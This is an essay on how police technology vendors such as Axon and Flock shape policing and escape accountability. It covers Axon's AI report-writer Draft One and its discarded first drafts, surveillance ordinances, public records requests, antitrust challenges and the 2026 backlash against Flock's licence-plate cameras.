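When Joh and Joo wrote, Axon's only serious competitor in platforms seemed to be Motorola Solutions, which sells police radios, cameras and dispatch software. Flock, which was best known for its licence-plate cameras, has since become another. It worked with Axon until early 2025, when the companies fell out and their chief executives exchanged accusatory letters. *Surveillance, Profits, and the Police*, Stanley and Yu's 2026 paper for the ACLU, reports that Axon and Flock now both sell licence-plate readers, surveillance cameras, drones, 911 services and software for real-time crime centres, the rooms where police watch live feeds from around a city. Axon's crime-centre software, Fusus, combines these feeds so that police can watch an entire city from one place, according to KQED's *Flock Is Catching Flak* (2026).

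Axon was still the largest provider of police body cameras in 2025, according to EFF, but a department looking for a platform now has at least three large companies to choose from. This counts against the fear that one company would take over the market, but it does less to relieve the worry about lock-in. Axon and Flock both want to supply what Stanley and Yu call an "operating system for police departments", on which everything else would run. A city might get a good price while they compete for its first contract, and then find it just as hard to leave as before.

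Cloud software also gives a vendor more control after the sale than Taser had over an early camera. A vendor can disable a camera remotely if a customer stops paying or gets into a dispute with the vendor. It can also keep its products away from independent testers. IPVM, a company that tests security equipment, can't test a Flock camera just by buying one, because the camera depends on Flock's cloud service and Flock decides who may use that service.

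### Draft One

In 2024 Axon launched Draft One, which writes police reports from body-camera audio. Draft One is a useful test of Joh's argument because Axon designed it years after her essay and can sell it to departments that already use Axon's cameras and storage.

A variant of ChatGPT uses the audio but not the video to write a draft, with bracketed gaps where the officer should add details. The officer edits the draft, signs a statement that he has reviewed it and copies the text into the department's records. EFF found in 2025 that the original draft disappeared as soon as the officer closed the window.

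If the final report describes a man making a threatening gesture, the officer may have added this from memory, or the software may have inferred it from what people were saying. If the officer's testimony later contradicts the report, the officer can blame the software, and that claim is very difficult to disprove without the first draft.

An Axon product manager told a roundtable that the company did not store the original draft "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon employee compared Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report. EFF replied that a report typed in a word processor has one author, whereas a Draft One report has two. That seems right, and Axon does not save the AI's original draft.

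Departments also struggled to identify which reports had involved AI. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, said they couldn't produce a list. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for that text. When police in Frederick, Colorado, had the same trouble, an Axon representative was able to help because the company itself tracked which reports had involved AI.

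Axon told the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre that Draft One had safeguards to make its use "visible at every stage". Its product page describes a log of when an officer generated a draft and signed off on it, "without storing the draft itself". Someone reading the log could tell whether an officer used AI, but not which words the AI wrote.

A document from Axon (2025), dated about two weeks before EFF published its findings, describes software that summarises the edits officers make to Draft One's text. The software removes personal details, and Axon keeps the resulting "insights" indefinitely. Axon could therefore study how officers changed its drafts, while a defence lawyer had no record of how a particular officer had changed a particular draft.

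Draft One fits Joh's definition of undue influence fairly well, because Axon made its product more attractive by reducing what a court could ask to see. But its customers wanted this too. After receiving a records request, an administrator at the Frederick police wrote to Axon, "We love having new toys until the public gets wind of them." As with the FBI and the stingray, both the public agency and the vendor benefited from secrecy.

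A vendor that sells both surveillance tools and report-writing software may also have an interest in what the reports say. In *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2026), Jay Stanley of the ACLU describes a training slideshow in which Vigilant, a licence-plate-reader company, recommended leaving its technology out of police reports where possible. Motorola bought Vigilant in 2019 and now also sells report-writing software, which it could, in principle, design to omit any mention of the technology. Stanley doubts that any company is doing this yet.

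Public officials have started to make some of these decisions themselves. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuses to accept reports that police wrote with AI. A 2025 California law, SB 524 (*Penal Code section 13663*), requires police to disclose the use of AI in a report and to keep the first draft as long as the report itself. They must also record who used the AI and which footage it processed. Vendors may not sell the information police give them or use it for most other purposes of their own, but they may access the processed data for "system refinement", which leaves Axon some room to keep learning from it.

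The police, not Axon, have the duty to keep the draft. EFF pointed out that departments would have to persuade Axon to change Draft One, save the drafts on their own, or stop using the product.

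## What did Joh propose, and what has happened since?

Both of the remedies Joh proposed in 2017 put pressure on police departments and local governments rather than on vendors. Residents can't make a company explain its product, because neither the constitutional limits on police nor public records laws apply to it. But the company needs to sell to a government that answers to voters. A city can refuse to buy until it has the information it wants, and a journalist can ask the city for records that the company would not hand over.

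### Approval before purchase

Joh's first recommendation was surveillance ordinances, local laws that require elected officials to approve surveillance technology before police acquire or use it. Seattle passed the first in 2013, after the discovery that its police had drones. City departments could not use new surveillance equipment until the council had given guidance on it, including how to limit its effects on privacy and anonymity. Santa Clara County, California, followed in 2016 with a law that also requires its sheriff and district attorney to report each year on how they used the technology and whether it captured images, sound or information about people they didn't suspect of anything.

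Oakland created a nine-member Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016. In April 2017 the commission proposed an ordinance that would void secrecy agreements. Joh quotes the proposal as covering "any surveillance-related contract", but this can't be meant literally, because Oakland could then have bought no surveillance technology. The council passed a narrower ordinance in 2018, which voids terms in new contracts, including nondisclosure agreements, if they conflict with the ordinance.

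A rule like this would probably have solved the problem with Tucson's stingray contract, because Harris could no longer have enforced its veto over what the city disclosed. It would have helped less in Baltimore, where the agreement was with the FBI. Even if Baltimore had canceled its promise, it couldn't have made the FBI lend it a stingray or approve a purchase, so it might have had to choose between being open with judges and having the device.

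The ordinances have a mixed record. Seattle's police bought Geofeedia, a program for monitoring social media, in 2014 without asking the council. The public found out only when a local newspaper reported it in 2016, and the city replaced its ordinance with a stricter one in 2017. San Francisco's voters loosened their city's 2019 ordinance in March 2024, and police there can now use a new technology for up to a year before they submit a policy for approval. Oakland's commission can only advise, and in December 2025 the council approved a contract with Flock that the commission had voted against recommending.

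Few places have such laws. Fidler (2020), in *Local Police Surveillance and the Administrative Fourth Amendment*, counted thirteen cities and one county with them by August 2020, in a country with roughly 12,000 local police departments.

Even a diligent council makes its decision after vendors have designed the technology, so it can reject a camera with a silent buffer but can't approve a better one unless a vendor sells it. A post on the legal blog Balkinization (2018) described police agencies as customers in highly concentrated markets, with few vendors to choose from and little guidance about which design features to ask for.

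Vendors can also make council approval look like a formality. Beryl Lipton, a researcher at EFF, describes a program in which Flock and Lexipol, a company that writes policies for police, help departments find grants for licence-plate readers and tailor their applications. A council has less reason to ask hard questions about a camera system with no upfront cost, although the city may have to pay for it once the grant runs out. Oakland's 2017 proposal addressed part of this problem by requiring council approval before any city agency accepted funds for surveillance technology.

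### Asking for the paperwork

Joh's second remedy, public records requests, had already worked when she recommended it. A journalist, Beau Hodai, used one to get Tucson's agreement with Harris. Mike Katz-Lacabe, a private citizen, discovered that several police agencies in Northern California had stingrays, then started the Center for Human Rights and Privacy to publish what he and others had collected. Comparing the agreements showed that they were strikingly similar. The ACLU identified 72 agencies that owned stingrays and warned that the true number was much higher.

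In 2014 and 2015, Senators Chuck Grassley and Patrick Leahy, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, repeatedly asked the Justice Department about its stingray policies, citing press reports. The department adopted its warrant policy in September 2015, about ten weeks after the senators sent a letter in June. Their questions probably helped, though courts and newspapers were also pressing the department.

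Requests can also expose what a vendor's staff do. Stanley and Yu recount that a resident of Dunwoody, Georgia, obtained documents indicating that Flock employees regularly watched live video from the company's cameras there. Some of the video came from the pool and gymnastics area of a Jewish community centre. The city council was already arguing about whether to approve a contract with Flock, so the documents could still affect its decision.

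This depended on one resident knowing what to ask for and being willing to keep asking. Police had used stingrays for years before requests exposed them, and most towns have nobody like Katz-Lacabe. A surveillance ordinance can fix part of this by requiring the police to publish reports without being asked. Neither requests nor ordinances can get information that only the vendor has, unless the city's contract requires the vendor to hand it over.

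### From city councils to antitrust law

In an October 2021 article for the journal *Science*, *The Corporate Shadow in Democratic Policing*, Joh described a conflict between public accountability and private interests when police departments are customers. She went beyond local action and recommended state and national legislation, according to UC Davis' *Facial Recognition, Cameras, Other Tools Police Use Raise Questions About Accountability*. She accepted that companies have justifiable concerns about their intellectual property, but said these could not become "an all-purpose shield against public accountability" when the customers are police.

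State laws would help the many small departments that have no bargaining power. A vendor can more easily ignore one town's request for a new feature than a rule covering every police department in California, such as the state's 2025 requirement to keep the first drafts of AI-written reports.

In *The Harms of Police Surveillance Technology Monopolies* (2022), Joh and Joo argue that antitrust law, the usual remedy for a dominant company, would not be enough in this market. American antitrust law mostly protects "consumer welfare", meaning low prices, good quality and a choice of products, and the consumer here is the police department. A platform that was cheap, reliable and popular with police could pass every antitrust test and still leave one private company in control of tools that affect everyone's privacy and liberty.

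Their main example is Axon's purchase of Vievu in 2018. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) challenged it in January 2020 under the Clayton Act, which forbids mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". Regulators measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage market share and adding the results. At the time, they presumed a merger illegal if it brought the total above 2,500 and raised it by more than 200 points. A company with half the market would exceed both thresholds by buying a rival with just over 2%. The FTC alleged that Axon's purchase exceeded both.

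The FTC also objected to promises the companies had made to each other. Safariland, which sold Vievu to Axon, had agreed not to compete with Axon in body cameras or in several products unrelated to the sale, including stun guns. The companies later cancelled that agreement, and Safariland settled with the FTC in 2020.

Axon kept fighting, mostly over whether the FTC could hear the case. It argued in federal court that the agency was unconstitutional, partly because it makes rules, enforces them and judges the resulting cases. Two lower courts told Axon to finish the FTC's process first, but in April 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that Axon could take its constitutional objections straight to a federal district court. The justices did not decide whether the objections were right or whether the purchase was legal.

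The FTC dropped the case in October 2023. Axon kept Vievu, and after more than three years of litigation no tribunal had ruled on whether the purchase had harmed competition. Joh and Joo had warned that delay would make the companies harder to separate. Baltimore and other local governments brought their own antitrust suit in 2023, arguing that the merger had made them overpay for body cameras.

A victory for the FTC might have restored a competitor and lowered prices, but it is harder to say what it would have done for accountability. Vendors compete to offer what police departments want, and some departments want secrecy, so a rival might well have offered report-writing software that, like Draft One, didn't save the first draft. But Joh and Joo's point is best taken as a limit on what antitrust law can do, not a reason to give up on it, because a city that wants openness needs another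 vendor to turn to.

They would rather governments use their buying power. Cities could require any product they buy to share information with competitors' products, which would make it cheaper to switch vendors, and federal regulators could encourage common standards. They take the space industry as their model. In 2007 the FTC let Boeing and Lockheed, then the only two companies able to launch the government's larger payloads, combine their rocket-launch businesses. NASA encouraged new companies to enter and tolerated some of their failures, and SpaceX eventually broke the monopoly.

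As Joh and Joo concede, this would be much harder in policing. NASA and the Defense Department are powerful customers with many engineers. A police department with eight officers has little power to get a new camera company started, though a state that bought cameras for all its departments might have enough.

### Who took up the argument

The influence of the 2017 essay is easiest to trace in Joh's later work. Joh and Joo cite it, with the wrong volume number, for its description of surveillance tools that private companies provide to police.

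Her argument also reached readers outside the law reviews, through the *Science* article rather than the essay. In *Police Outsourcing Reduces Transparency*, published in Criminal Legal News, Accurso quotes her on trade secrets and nondisclosure agreements. He takes the material from the technology blog Techdirt and doesn't mention the essay.

Stanley and Yu's 2026 paper for the ACLU is closer to the essay in substance. They write that private companies escape the checks that apply to government, and that police have invoked trade secrets to avoid disclosing evidence. But they don't name Joh or her essay, so the paper is better treated as a parallel than as evidence of her influence. On local approval, Joh drew on the ACLU's work, citing its model ordinance in 2017.

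The two sets of proposals overlap on transparency and community approval. The ACLU paper also proposes antitrust enforcement, without Joh and Joo's doubts about what it can achieve. It goes further than Joh in proposing to end mass surveillance systems such as Flock's network and to stop police from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get. A federal bill to ban such purchases passed the House of Representatives in 2024 but died in the Senate.

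The paper's most distinctive proposal is to prevent vendors from reading police data. Officers usually dock their body cameras at the end of a shift, and the video goes to the vendor's cloud storage. The station could encrypt the video before sending it, with a key that only the department holds. The vendor couldn't open, search, translate or analyse the encrypted files, so the department would need software on its own computers for those tasks. The FBI's security policy already recommends against giving cloud companies the keys to criminal justice data, but allows it.

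Encryption would have prevented something like the Dunwoody episode, and it would stop a company from training AI on police video without permission. Joh's worry about design would remain, because a vendor that can't see the footage still decides what the camera can capture, including whether it records sound in its buffer.

### The backlash against Flock

Klippenstein (2026) reported in *Deflocked* that nearly 300 state and local governments had dropped Flock, a major surveillance vendor, since January 2026. He also reported that the company, which investors had valued at $8.4 billion in April, laid off about a third of its staff after another 18% had taken buyouts.

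People objected to agencies sharing data and to its possible use in immigration enforcement, among other things. Misuse by police officers drew much of the attention. *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026) cites a Washington Post count of more than 50 cases by August in which officers had searched licence-plate databases for unauthorized purposes, often to follow wives, girlfriends or exes. By September, Milwaukee's FOX6 had documented at least 148 cases of alleged Flock misuse nationwide, as Polcyn (2026) reported in *Kenosha police ending Flock contract, moving to Axon*.

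Police officials in San Jose, California, said an officer had looked up a woman who had accused his cousin of domestic violence and told the cousin where she had been. The department fired him, but he faced no criminal charges, partly because California's law on unauthorized searches does not cover licence-plate data.

Governments responded mainly by regulating the police. At the end of September 2026, Missouri's governor, Mike Kehoe, ordered officers to state a legitimate purpose for each search. He also ordered agencies to audit searches monthly and delete records within 30 days, except those needed for an active investigation.

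Flock had already cut its default period for keeping records from 30 days to seven in August, though customers can choose a different period. EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) called this the company's most consequential reform, but objected that companies should not be "deciding how much privacy we deserve".

Missouri's limit is the same as Flock's old default, so an agency that had never changed the setting could keep its records as long after the governor's order as before it. Flock's new default was stricter than the state's rule.

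Wyoming's legislators considered a bill that would leave the vendor much less to decide. It would require police to delete a record within three minutes unless the plate was relevant to an active investigation or a violation of the law. The cameras could still alert police to a stolen car as it drove past, but an officer could not look up where an ex-girlfriend had parked last Tuesday, as he could under a limit of seven or 30 days.

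The bill would also ban the cameras from capturing anything except the plate. Flock's cameras record a car's make, model and distinctive features as searchable tags, which gave the company an advantage over competitors, according to Techdirt's *Flock Safety Decides To Implement A Few Changes* (2026). Flock would have to remove this feature to do business in Wyoming. The bill comes closer than Missouri's order to what Joh wanted, because elected officials would decide part of the product's design.

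### Does a new vendor help?

Many of the cities leaving Flock are keeping licence-plate readers. Kenosha, Wisconsin, is moving to Axon. In October 2026 Reno's council voted 5–2 for an eight-year, $21.8 million agreement with Axon that includes readers to replace its Flock cameras (Heath, 2026, *Flock is out in Reno*). Cleveland's mayor proposed a contract with Axon in November (Lewis and Castele, 2026, *Cleveland looks to drop Flock, use Axon license plate readers*). Fresno's council approved one in December over residents' objections (Morano, 2026, *Axon cameras in Fresno replace Flock, despite outcry from residents*).

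Changing vendors can solve problems specific to the old one. If residents object to Flock's employees watching live video, or to its nationwide search network, leaving Flock at least ends their city's part in that. But an officer can misuse any company's database to track an ex. Axon also faces a proposed class action alleging that its license plate readers tracked millions of California drivers in violation of state privacy law, according to IBTimes UK's *Axon Sued for Allegedly Collecting Data on Millions of California Drivers* (2026).

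The departures show that lock-in has limits. Licence-plate reader companies are probably easier to leave than body-camera companies, because police may have to keep video of a shooting for years, whereas most plate records expire within weeks. A city that changes reader companies therefore has little old data to move.

But a city that moves to Axon may find it harder to switch again. Cleveland's police already use other Axon products, and Fresno's police were the first in the country to adopt Axon's records software, in 2019. Adding licence-plate readers gives these departments one more product to replace if they leave Axon. Reno's agreement runs for eight years, longer than the five-year contracts that worried Joh and Joo.

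Albany, California, a small city next to Berkeley, decided differently. Its contract with Flock was about to expire in September 2026, and the council voted against a new one with Motorola for fewer cameras, amid concerns about privacy and immigration enforcement. The vote left the city without a replacement vendor, as Aleksey (2026) reported in *Flock is out*.
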